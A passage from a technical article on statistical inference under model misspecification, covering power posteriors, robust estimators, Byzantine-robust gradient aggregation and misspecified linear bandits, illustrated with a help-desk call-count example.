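For the night shift with w = 1, U is 0.04. Giving more weight to an hour with x calls moves the posterior mean at a rate of about 0.01(x − 4), so W is about 100 × 12 × 0.01² = 0.12. The new power is 0.04/0.12 = 1/3, as before.

In Tanaka's simulations this procedure generally gave coverage near 95%, but coverage stayed too low in quantile regression with small samples. Syring and Martin (2019) proposed a more direct approach, which tries different powers and measures their coverage on resampled data. It needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior fits in Tanaka's experiments, compared with two for the new method. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) notes that tuning for coverage can give different posteriors for the same model, depending on the coverage level the analyst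 chooses.

Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by testing predictions. It goes through the data in order, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and scores each power by the average loss of parameter values drawn from the posterior, instead of the loss of their mixture. This removes the mixture's advantage in the regression example, because a collection of bad curves scores badly even if their mixture fits well. For the polynomials, SafeBayes picked a power of about 0.4, and its predictions were close to the best possible. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment.

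Treating w as another unknown and estimating it by maximising the likelihood of the data, as a Bayesian might first do, performed very poorly when Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of it in regression. This is probably because the method relies on the same log-score that caused the problem.

Predictive performance may also reveal little about w. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that, as the sample grows, the power posterior's predictions approach those of maximum likelihood for any bounded w. In the idle hours example, tripling w likewise barely changed the forecast. A manager who wants a reliable interval for the mean should therefore choose w for coverage, even if another value predicts slightly better.

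### Why one power can't correct every parameter

Suppose the desk also has a weekend shift where the calls do follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and the manager logs 100 hours of each shift. The model has a separate mean for each shift. With w = 1, the weekend interval covers its mean 95% of the time and the night interval 74%. With w = 1/3, the night interval covers its mean 95% of the time, but the weekend interval is 1.7 times too wide and covers its mean more than 99.9% of the time. With w = 1/2, coverage is 89% for the night shift and 99.4% for the weekend shift.

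With several parameters, A and B are matrices, and the posterior covariance A⁻¹/(nw) equals the sandwich covariance only if B = A/w. Changing w rescales the whole posterior covariance matrix without changing its shape. Tanaka therefore chooses w for one quantity at a time, such as the night mean or the difference between the two means, and each quantity may need its own posterior.

Dependence between observations also changes the right power, which falls from 0.33 to about 0.15 in the earlier case where counts from the same night were correlated. Tanaka's method can handle this by reweighting whole nights instead of hours.

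Jewson describes two ways to match the entire sandwich covariance. One changes the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction. The other replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic function of its gradient, scaled by an estimate of the gradient's variance. A third option is bagging, which refits the posterior to many resampled versions of the data and averages the results. *Variational bagging* (2025) applies bagging to fast approximate posteriors. If the manager bagged exact posteriors for the night shift, resampling 100 hours each time, the variance would be about 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. The interval would be slightly too wide, covering the mean about 98% of the time, but the manager wouldn't have to choose w.

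### Allowing for a small error in the model

With a fixed power, the posterior still shrinks to a point as the data grow, which is appropriate if θ* is the target. But an analyst who thinks some unknown process has slightly distorted the data may want the parameter that applied before the distortion, which no amount of distorted data will locate exactly.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, handle this with a coarsened posterior, which conditions on the model producing data whose distribution lies within some distance of the observed one, rather than exactly the observed data as in standard Bayes. The analyst usually doesn't know the right distance and so gives it a probability distribution too.

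They use a coin to explain the method. The question is whether an experiment has a success rate of exactly 50%, and the analyst expects recording errors to shift the observed rate by about 0.02. If the distance is a KL divergence with an exponential prior, this tolerance corresponds to a constant α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The coarsened posterior is then very nearly the ordinary one with the sample size n replaced by

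1/(1/n + 1/α).

This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power α/(n + α), which falls as the number of observations, n, grows. The data never count for more than 1,250 observations, however many there are.

Suppose 100,000 trials give a success rate of 51%, and the prior puts even odds on the true rate being exactly 50% or being drawn uniformly from all possible rates. Standard Bayesian updating gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. The coarsened posterior can still reject a hypothesis when the discrepancy is large. If the observed rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the probability of the 50% hypothesis falls to about 0.4%.

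Miller and Dunson also consider data from two groups, each with a slightly skewed distribution. An analyst who models the groups as normal curves and estimates their number from the data will find more and more groups as the sample grows, because reproducing one skewed shape takes several normal curves. With the coarsened posterior, the estimate stays at two. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) describes raising the likelihood to a fractional power as a general approximation to the coarsened posterior when the distance is an estimate of KL divergence.

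The tolerance is a judgement, and the data may provide little information about it. If the distortion is smaller than expected, the posterior will be wider than it needs to be. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, note that setting the tolerance by the usual heuristic can require dozens of runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard and often slow method for sampling from a posterior. They found that coarsening worked well in many scenarios but failed in some simple ones, and it does not formally guarantee a correct answer.

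### Limiting the pull of outliers

Reducing w does not correct a posterior centred in the wrong place. Suppose someone types 400 instead of 4 for a single hour. If the other 99 hours average 4 calls, the Poisson estimate rises from 4 to 7.96. With w = 1/3, the posterior is wider but still centred near 8. This happens because the log-likelihood falls without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a single impossible record can outweigh all the others.

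The second repair replaces the log-likelihood with a loss that has a limit. A common choice comes from the β-divergence, an alternative to KL divergence:

ℓ_β(x,θ) = −p(x;θ)^β/β + Σ_z p(z;θ)^(1+β)/(1+β).

Here β is a positive number that the analyst chooses, and the sum runs over all possible counts z. The gradient of the first term is the ordinary log-likelihood gradient multiplied by −p(x;θ)^β, so observations with low probability under the model count for less. The second term compensates for this weighting, so minimizing the loss still recovers the true parameter when the model is correct. As β approaches zero, all the weights approach 1 and the method reduces to ordinary likelihood.

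With β = 0.5 and θ = 4, an hour with 4 calls gets a weight of 0.44, while an hour with 400 calls gets a weight that is zero to more than 300 decimal places, so the typing error no longer affects the estimate.

But the same weighting also moves the estimate when the large counts are genuine. If the night calls follow the negative binomial distribution and every record is correct, the Poisson parameter that minimises the expected β-loss for β = 0.5 is about 3.2, not 4, because the busy hours are improbable under a Poisson distribution and get little weight. A manager who needs the mean for staffing would be better off with the ordinary likelihood and w = 1/3. Jewson explains that losses that agree under a correct model lead to different parameter values under a wrong one. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether the extreme values are mistakes or part of what the manager wants to know.

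The new loss also needs its own w. Probabilities have to add up to one, which fixes the scale of a log-likelihood, but doubling any other loss would leave the best parameter unchanged and halve the posterior variance. Tanaka's procedure works here too, because it requires only the value of the loss at each posterior sample.

An analyst can also keep Bayes' rule and use a model with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one. Jewson cites a regression study in which even these tails were not heavy enough to remove the influence of outliers in some cases. A better model is still the best remedy if the analyst can find one that remains easy to interpret.

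### Powers above one in deep learning

All of these repairs use a power below 1 when the model is overconfident, but neural networks seemed to predict better with a power above 1. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of networks that classify images and film reviews. Standard Bayes predicted worse than ordinary training, and sharpening the posterior improved the predictions. They called this improvement the cold posterior effect.

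They raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power w above 1. With a normal prior, this is equivalent to raising only the likelihood to the power w and dividing the prior's variance by w. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better prior.

Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that w = 1 is wrong because the likelihood ignores how image data sets are curated. Suppose three people label each image independently and the curators keep only the images on which all three agree. If each person chooses the correct label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The likelihood for a retained label therefore contains a third power, and w = 3 corrects an analysis that treats the label as one person's opinion.

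Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used hundreds of processors to sample the posterior more accurately. When they trained without data augmentation (shifted or flipped copies of images), they found little evidence that colder posteriors do better. Augmentation makes the number of observations unclear, because a flipped photograph is neither a new image nor an exact repeat. But Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built likelihoods that account for augmentation properly and still found that colder posteriors did better, so miscounting the observations can't be the whole explanation.

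*The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (Zhang et al., 2024) shows that when a power above 1 helps, the standard posterior underfits the data, whether because of the prior or the likelihood. This covers many of the earlier explanations without distinguishing between them, and no single cause seems to account for every case. The 2025 convergence result suggests that w should hardly affect predictions with enough data, but a network with more parameters than training images may be far from having enough.

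The finding is consistent with the night shift calculation. Wenzel and colleagues measured how good the predictions were, while the manager's w = 1/3 was chosen for the coverage of an interval. A sharper posterior can predict better and still give intervals that are too narrow.

### Checking the model's predictions

A posterior predictive check tests a fitted model by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. The analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set the same size as the real one, calculates a summary of the simulated data, and repeats this many times. If the same summary of the real data falls far outside the simulated range, the model fails to reproduce that feature of the data.

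For the night shift, the ratio of variance to mean is a good summary because the real value of 3 lies far outside the simulated range. The mean would be useless because the manager fitted the model to data with a mean of 4. The simulated means are therefore centred at 4, and the check would pass for almost any spread in the counts.

The posterior with w = 1/3 fails the ratio check just as badly, because every Poisson distribution has a variance-to-mean ratio of 1. Raising the likelihood to a power can correct the interval for θ, but the model still fails the check.

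Zafar and Nicholls nevertheless proposed in 2024 to choose the learning rate w with a predictive check, and reported promising results on a model of how word meanings change over time. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines the idea in the ordinary linear model with normal noise. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same p-value for every w. If the variance is unknown and the analyst uses the standard uninformative prior, the p-value doesn't depend on the data, so the data can't affect the choice of w. An analyst can test for this problem in advance by running the check on different data sets to see whether the p-value changes.

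### When the model is a simulator

For some models, nobody can calculate the likelihood. An epidemic model, for example, may be a program that takes an infection rate and produces a random outbreak. Neural posterior estimation handles such models by training a network on simulated data. The analyst draws many values of the parameters θ from the prior, simulates a data set for each, and reduces each data set to a few summaries. The analyst then trains the network to output a distribution for θ from those summaries, and applies the trained network to summaries of the real data.

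Training constrains the network only on data the simulator produces. Suppose the night manager's simulator generates 100 Poisson counts, and the summaries are their mean and variance. In simulated data both are close to θ, but the mean is more accurate, and the exact posterior uses only the mean. Suppose the network instead learns to estimate θ as 0.9 times the mean plus 0.1 times the variance. In simulations with θ = 4, its typical error is only 4% larger than that of the best estimate, so ordinary testing might not reveal a problem. For the real log, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, it returns 4.8. Its posterior still has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the true mean is four standard deviations away. The exact posterior under the same wrong model would at least be centred on 4.

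Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, tested several neural methods on simulators with different kinds of mistakes and found that the damage could be severe. None of the remedies they tried worked in every case.

One way to detect the problem is to check whether the real summaries look like simulated ones. Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, train the network so that the summaries of simulated data follow a simple known distribution, then measure how far the real summaries fall from it. A simpler version of this test is enough for the night shift. When θ is 4, the variance of 100 simulated counts is typically 4 ± 0.6, so the observed variance of 12 is about 13 standard deviations too high. The test depends on which summaries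 are kept. If the manager had kept only the mean, the real value of 4 would have looked normal.

Ward and colleagues (2022) propose a correction in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*. They assume that each real summary equals a simulated one plus an error that is usually tiny but sometimes large. The method first infers which simulated summaries could have given rise to the real ones, then feeds those to the network. If only the variance is wrong, both corrected summaries are near 4, and the network returns 4.

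The manager can't tell from the data which summary is wrong, though. A mean of 4 and a variance of 12 could also come from θ = 12 with a large error in the mean. If the manager's prior for θ is flat and a large error is equally likely in either summary, the corrected posterior will put roughly half its probability near 4 and half near 12. If the manager considers a large error ten times as likely in the variance as in the mean, about 91% will be near 4. Most of that 91% will lie in a peak with the Poisson width of about 0.2, so the interval will still be too narrow.

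*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reviews such error models alongside more robust summaries and the generalised posteriors described above. In *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, Wehenkel and colleagues (2024) instead use a small set of real observations where the true parameter has been measured to learn how real data correspond to simulated data. On four synthetic tasks and two real ones, their method gave informative intervals with good coverage. It can't help when the simulator is the only way to learn about the parameter, because then there are no measured cases.

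## How can an estimate survive when some of its inputs are corrupt?

Sometimes a model is right about most of the data, and the trouble lies in a few records that come from somewhere else, such as a typing slip or a broken sensor. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber gave this case, contamination, its standard form. The data come from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where P₀ is the distribution of interest, ε is the fraction of corrupt records, and Q can be any distribution at all. The analyst wants to learn about P₀ but only has data from P. Maximum likelihood would fit P, corrupt records included.

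### Mean, median and Huber's compromise

Suppose a help desk manager times nine calls at 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 minutes, and someone types one of the 10s as 100. The mean doubles from 10 to 20, while the median stays at 10.

Huber's estimator lies between the two. It is the value T that minimises Σρ(xᵢ − T), where

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

Small deviations count by their square, as for the mean, and large ones by their absolute size, as for the median. At the minimum, the deviations xᵢ − T add up to zero after each is limited to the range from −k to k. With k = 1.5 minutes, the call of 8 minutes contributes −1.5, and the calls of 12 and 100 minutes contribute 1.5 each. The other six calls contribute their full deviations, so 1.5 − 6(T − 10) = 0 and T is 10.25. If the typist had entered 1,000,000 instead of 100, T would still be 10.25.

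Two measures describe this kind of resistance. The influence function gives the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny fraction ε of the data sits at the value x:

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)P₀ + εδₓ) − T(P₀)]/ε as ε → 0,

where δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean this is x minus the true mean, which has no limit. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupt data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is effectively zero in a large sample. The median of nine calls survives four bad values but not five.

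The last three columns below assume a large sample. The influence and efficiency columns also assume that clean call lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one minute.

| Estimator | Clean calls | One 10 typed as 100 | One 10 typed as 1,000,000 | Largest influence | Breakdown point | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 20 | 111,120 | unlimited | 0% | 100% |
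| Huber, k = 1.5 | 10 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 1.73 | 50% | 96% |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 50% | 64% |

Efficiency here is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the estimator. If every record is sound, the median needs about 157 calls to be as precise as the mean of 100 calls, and Huber's estimator needs about 104. Huber's estimator is appealing because it protects against a typing error and needs only a few extra calls.

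The common rule of deleting values more than three standard deviations from the mean before averaging can miss outliers, because they inflate the standard deviation too. With the 100 in the data, the standard deviation is 30 minutes, so the 100 is only 2.67 standard deviations from the mean of 20. No value in a sample of nine can be further out than that, so the rule would keep even the 1,000,000. Measuring the spread by the median distance from the median, which is one minute here, avoids the problem.

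Some error remains however clever the estimator. With 10% contamination, two normal distributions whose means are 0.28 standard deviations apart can produce exactly the same mixture P, if Q fills in the difference. No amount of data can then tell them apart, and no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 standard deviations. The median reaches this limit in large samples. (The calculation supposes that the clean data are symmetric. For skewed data such as the night shift counts, the median misses the mean even if every record is correct.)

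### Why many dimensions are harder

Suppose each record holds d = 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A clean record typically lies about √d = 100 from the true mean, because its squared deviations add up to about 10,000. Now suppose 10% of the records are corrupt, and each of these exceeds the true mean by exactly 1 in every measurement. A corrupt record is also 100 from the true mean, and none of its measurements looks odd.

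The average moves by 0.1 in every coordinate, for a total error of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is worse, because each median moves by about 0.14, for a total error of about 14. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that most natural generalisations of the median can err by order ε√d in this way. The Tukey median, which takes every direction in the data into account, reduces the error to order ε, but computing it is intractable in general.

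In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) found a way round this. Their starting point is that corrupt records can only move the average a long way if they pull together. If they lie in random directions, they mostly cancel out and can stay in the data. If a fraction ε of the records moves the average by δ in some direction, those records must lie on average at least δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. They therefore add at least

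ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared distance from the true mean in that direction, which makes the variance there abnormally large.

In the example, the corruption shows up in the direction that weights all 10,000 measurements equally. Along that direction, clean records have a standard deviation of 1 and every corrupt record has a value of 100. The variance is therefore about 901, when it would be 1 without the corrupt records.

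The filter searches for such a direction and cleans the data along it:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining records.
2. Find the direction in which the records have the largest variance (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the average along that direction, remove records that are too far out, and go back to step 1.

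For step 4, Diakonikolas and Kane choose a cut-off beyond which there are far more records than a normal distribution would produce, and remove the records beyond it. Over two thirds of the removed records must then be corrupt. A randomised version is more likely to remove a record the larger its squared distance. Both versions may discard some clean records, but they remove enough corrupt ones to make progress. In the example, a single pass removes the whole corrupt group.

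For normally distributed data, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε) in any dimension. With ε = 0.1 this expression is about 0.15, though the theory allows a constant factor in front, while the coordinate-wise median has an error of 14. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who inspects the sample before replacing up to εn of its n records, which is a stronger attack than Huber's model allows. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm of a broad type can do better against such an adversary.

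The filter relies on a condition called stability. Removing any small fraction of the clean records must leave the average of the rest near the true mean and their variance near 1 in every direction. Normal data satisfy this with high probability if the sample size is at least of order d/ε², which is about a million records in the example. The analyst must also know the clean variance roughly, because otherwise a direction in which clean records naturally vary a lot would look like corruption. If the analyst knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the best possible error grows to order σ√ε.

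Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another fast method in 2016. It removes extreme outliers, then splits the space into a low-variance half and a high-variance half. Corrupt records can't have moved the average far in the low-variance half, so the method keeps the average there and repeats the procedure on the other half. For normal data with known variance, the error bound has an extra factor of √log d in d dimensions, which is about 3 when d is 10,000.

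*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation of the first filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because many of its steps were too conservative. A revised version worked in hundreds of dimensions.

### One bad gradient among ten

Data-parallel training has the same problem at every step, except that the corrupt inputs are gradients from machines rather than records. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may send any message at all, through malice or malfunction. Suppose ten machines each send the gradient for a single parameter. Nine send values near 1, and a faulty one sends −1,000,000. The average is about −99,999, so the next update would move the parameter far in the wrong direction.

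Many training programs clip the averaged gradient, shrinking it to a set length if it is longer. With a limit of 1, clipping turns −99,999 into −1, which has a normal size but still the wrong sign, so the update raises the loss. Clipping each machine's gradient before averaging gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which has the right sign. The median of the ten values is near 1.

The faulty value needn't be so extreme. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine machine can set any weighted sum of the gradients to any value, provided its own weight isn't zero. Sending −59 is enough to make the average −5 in this example.

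Their alternative, Krum, selects one machine's gradient. If up to f of the n machines may be faulty, Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the gradient with the lowest score. With ten machines and one fault, each score covers seven neighbours. A healthy machine's score is small because there are eight other healthy machines to supply those neighbours, while the faulty machine's score is about 7 trillion.

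Restricting the score to near neighbours prevents a trick that requires two faulty machines. Suppose eight machines send 1, one faulty machine sends −1,000,000, and the other sends −111,110, which is roughly the average of all ten values. The average has the smallest total squared distance to the values, so a rule that counted every distance would pick −111,110.

Krum requires n > 2f + 2, and its proof also requires the gradient to be large compared with its noise. With ten machines and one fault, the true gradient must be longer than 4.8 times the typical error of a single machine's estimate. This is hard to satisfy late in training, when gradients shrink but the noise may not. Larger batches help, but halving the noise takes four times as many examples. Krum also loses most of the benefit of averaging ten gradients because it chooses only one.

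The trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) keeps more of that benefit. For each parameter, the program sorts the values from all machines, drops a fixed fraction from each end, and averages the rest. With ten machines and a fraction of 10%, it drops the −1,000,000 and the largest healthy value, then averages the other eight.

They also work out what accuracy is possible. If m machines hold n examples each and a fraction α of the machines is Byzantine, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

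α/√n + 1/√(nm)

for losses with a clear single minimum. The first term comes from the faulty machines and the second from ordinary sampling noise. With 100 machines, 10,000 examples on each and 10% of the machines faulty, both terms equal 0.001. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and the median adds a term of order 1/n.

These rates leave out the number of parameters, d, which matters for the same reason as before. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if we assume only that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in each direction, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean cannot avoid an error of order σ√(εd). The best possible order is σ√ε, which is 1,000 times smaller for a model with a million parameters. Filtering would close this gap in principle, but ten gradients are far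 too few to estimate how gradients normally vary in a million directions.

### When the median fails without any fault

Robust rules can make an estimate worse even when every machine works. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give an example in which each gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median of an odd number of these gradients is always +1 or −1, however many machines there are, and so is Krum's output.

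They then trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with one digit making up half the examples, another a quarter, and so on. Gradients from the same digit resemble each other, so the median-type rules kept selecting gradients from the two most common digits. The model learned those two but not the other eight. The rules had treated rare but valid examples as outliers, much as the β-divergence discounts genuine busy hours.

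Karimireddy and colleagues consider these rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where gradient noise is close to normally distributed. They are more cautious about using them with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks, where gradients often have heavy tails.

A Byzantine machine can also do harm gradually, by sending a gradient that is slightly wrong in the same direction at every step. The error is smaller than the normal variation among healthy machines, so no rule that looks at one step alone can recognise it, but the effects accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for some problems, any such rule leaves an excess loss of at least order δσ²/μ however long training lasts, where δ is the fraction of faulty machines, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

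The remedy is to have each machine send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. Suppose each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest gradient. If the true gradient changes slowly, the noise in a healthy machine's message falls to about 23% of its former standard deviation, while a constant error stays the same size. An error of one standard deviation, too small to notice in a single gradient, is then 4.4 times the standard deviation of the reduced noise.

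One method combines momentum with centered clipping, which limits how far each machine's message can pull the result away from a common centre. With a single parameter, repeating the clipping until the result stops changing gives Huber's estimator again.

The history helps only if the same machines stay faulty. If a different set of machines could turn Byzantine at every step, the lower bound would apply to every method. Permanent and intermittent hardware faults fit the assumption because the defect stays on one device. Transient faults don't fit it, but they are unlikely to push in the same direction step after step, as the worst case requires.

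### When honest machines disagree

So far, all healthy machines have drawn their data from the same source. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data, and their gradients can differ even when no machine is faulty. Suppose nine machines send 1 and the tenth sends −8. If the tenth machine is healthy but has unusual users, the correct average is 0.1. If it is faulty, the correct average is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them.

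The argument holds more generally. Let ζ be the standard deviation that honest gradients may have around their average, and let δ be the fraction of machines that may be faulty. In the worst case, the error is at least

½ζ√(δ/(1 − δ)).

In the example, ζ is 2.7 and δ is 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.45. Collecting more data on each machine doesn't lower it, because the differences between the machines are real. A server could do better only with outside information, such as a trusted sample of the tenth machine's data.

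Existing rules are weaker when honest messages differ from one another. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) cites a proof that, for most leading rules, the error bound is proportional to the largest deviation among the honest messages. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) designed attacks that exploit such differences and significantly reduced performance.

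One proposed defence, bucketing, averages the gradients in small random groups, then applies a robust rule to the group averages. These averages usually differ less than the individual gradients do. But one faulty machine corrupts its group's average, so with groups of two, one faulty machine in ten becomes one corrupt average in five. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences at any given step, even without faults. The paper instead proposes replacing each gradient with an average of its nearest neighbours. In tests on small photographs with two faulty machines out of 17, this method estimated the average gradient of the non-faulty machines more accurately than bucketing did.

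### Costs and benefits in a large training run

In a training run, robust aggregation limits the damage at the step where the fault occurs, and nobody has to know which machine is at fault. It also suits federated learning, where the organiser can't inspect the participants' hardware or repeat their work.

Tests on language models in 2026 used small set-ups. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) trained a model with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare, using 20 workers, three of them faulty. Each worker had a different stretch of text. Perplexity, roughly the number of characters that remain plausible as the next one, fell from over 60 to between 10 and 12 for all the methods compared. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) used larger models, with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters,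 but ran its federated experiments on a single workstation. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tested a simpler model, a regression that classifies data, with 10% or 20% of the machines faulty. Training with the median or trimmed mean stayed stable, but faults left the result further from a fit to the full data set.

Protection also adds work to every step of a large run in a data centre, including the many steps without a fault. If the gradient noise is normal, the median of ten values has about 38% more variance than their average, so it takes about 38% more examples to get an equally precise gradient. The trimmed mean needs only about 5% more. The methods also differ in computing time. Krum compares every pair of machines, so doubling the number of machines quadruples the work. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a method whose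 running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input, with little loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

Communication is another obstacle. Standard routines sum the gradients as they pass between machines, so no machine holds the ten separate values needed for a median. The engineers could divide the parameters among the machines and have each one collect all ten values for every parameter in its share, but they would have to replace a carefully tuned part of the system.

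In a data centre, unlike in federated learning, the operator controls the data and can give the same examples to several machines to compare the results. If three machines compute each share, a majority vote recovers the exact gradient when one of them fails, but this triples the arithmetic. Recomputing only suspicious steps takes much less computation if faults are rare and can be detected. Robust aggregation is more attractive when faults are frequent, or when they are too subtle to trigger an alarm but large enough to stand out when the gradients are compared.

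The median protects only the step that combines the gradients. Blanchard and colleagues assume the server that combines them is reliable, and suggest running duplicate servers to meet that assumption. If a chip computes the median correctly but then makes a mistake updating its own copy of the parameters, that copy will differ from the others.

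## How much is lost when a system acts on a misspecified model?

The methods so far take the data as given, but a program that acts on its model affects which data it collects. Suppose the help desk installs a program that chooses a script for each call and records the caller's rating from 0 to 1. If its model wrongly predicts that a script works badly, the program won't use that script, so it won't collect the ratings that would correct the prediction.

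Choosing the script with the highest prediction also favours overestimates. Suppose 100 scripts are equally good and the program's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The script with the highest prediction will typically look about 0.25 better than it is.

A program can make a good choice with a bad model. If two scripts have true ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the program still picks the right one. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) is about learning in such cases. If no prediction is wrong by more than e, the chosen option's true rating is at most 2e below the best option's, because the program may overrate its choice by e and underrate the best option by e. The maximum loss depends on how small e can be when the model is wrong.

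### A small error in a linear model

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward, and the choice doesn't affect which actions are available later. In the linear version, each action has d numerical features, and the learner assumes that the action's average reward is a weighted sum of them. Let ε now be the misspecification, meaning that the best weights give a sum within ε of the true average reward for every action.

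Suppose a linear model with d features can predict every action's reward to within ε, given the right weights. A learner that was told those weights would lose at most 2ε per step. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that a learner that has to find the weights in a reasonable number of trials may lose about ε√d per step. With ε = 0.01 and d = 400, that is about 0.2 instead of 0.02.

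To see where the √d comes from, suppose the help desk program has 400 settings and can turn each one up or down. The reward is the change in the average rating. The program turns each setting up by one full unit on its own and sees no change at all, so a linear fit predicts that the settings don't matter. But perhaps each setting really contributes 0.01 per unit in one direction or the other, and a departure of 0.01 from the linear model happens to cancel this in every single-setting trial. An action that turns all 400 settings by 1/20 of a unit, each in its better direction, would then gain

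400 × 0.01 × 1/20 = 0.2.

The program would have to guess the directions, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Trying a few reveals little, because a random combination typically gains or loses only about 0.01, and another small departure can hide that.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. For some sets of features, a learner that wants to guarantee a loss below L needs on average at least

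½ exp[ (d − 1)/8 · (ε/L)² ]

trials, even if the rewards have no noise. In the example, a guarantee of 0.015 takes at least two billion trials and a guarantee of 0.02 takes about 130,000. At 0.2 the formula gives less than one, so it no longer rules anything out. The proof relies on the fact that a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. Give each action its own direction, and let one action earn L while all the others earn nothing. A linear function that points along the good action's direction then fits every reward to within ε, but the learner can find that action only by trying them one at a time.

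They also give a method that comes close to this limit. The learner uses optimal experimental design to choose trial actions so that no prediction depends too heavily on the observed rewards, then fits the linear model by least squares. Each prediction is a weighted sum of observed rewards, each of which may differ from the linear model by up to ε. The design keeps the total size of the weights in that sum below √(2d), which is about 28 here. A prediction is therefore wrong by at most 0.01 + 0.28 = 0.29, and the chosen action's reward is at most 0.59 below the best available. This bound is about three times 0.2 because of the constants, but the method needs only about 2,900 noise-free trials, however many actions there are.

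With noisy rewards, the average loss over n steps is of order

√(d/n) + ε√d,

leaving out logarithmic factors. After 10,000 steps both terms are 0.2 in the example. After a million, the first has fallen to 0.02 and the second hasn't changed. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *Interactive Machine Learning* also notes.

Predicting outcomes is easier than choosing actions. If new actions come from the same distribution as the trial actions, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², so with enough data the typical error is about 0.01. The linear fit in the settings example predicts single-setting changes perfectly and fails only on the rare combination that would be most valuable for an optimiser to find.

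### When the data point the wrong way

Optimistic algorithms, a popular approach to bandit problems, add an uncertainty bonus to each action's predicted reward and pick the action with the highest total. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features in which LinUCB, a standard version of this method, fails badly. The true weights are ½ and −½. In the first half of the rounds, the only available action alternates between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Under the linear model, these actions would earn 0.005 and −0.005, but departures from the model of −0.01 and 0.01 change the rewards to −0.005 and 0.005. These rewards fit weights of −½ and ½ perfectly, so LinUCB estimates both weights with the wrong sign.

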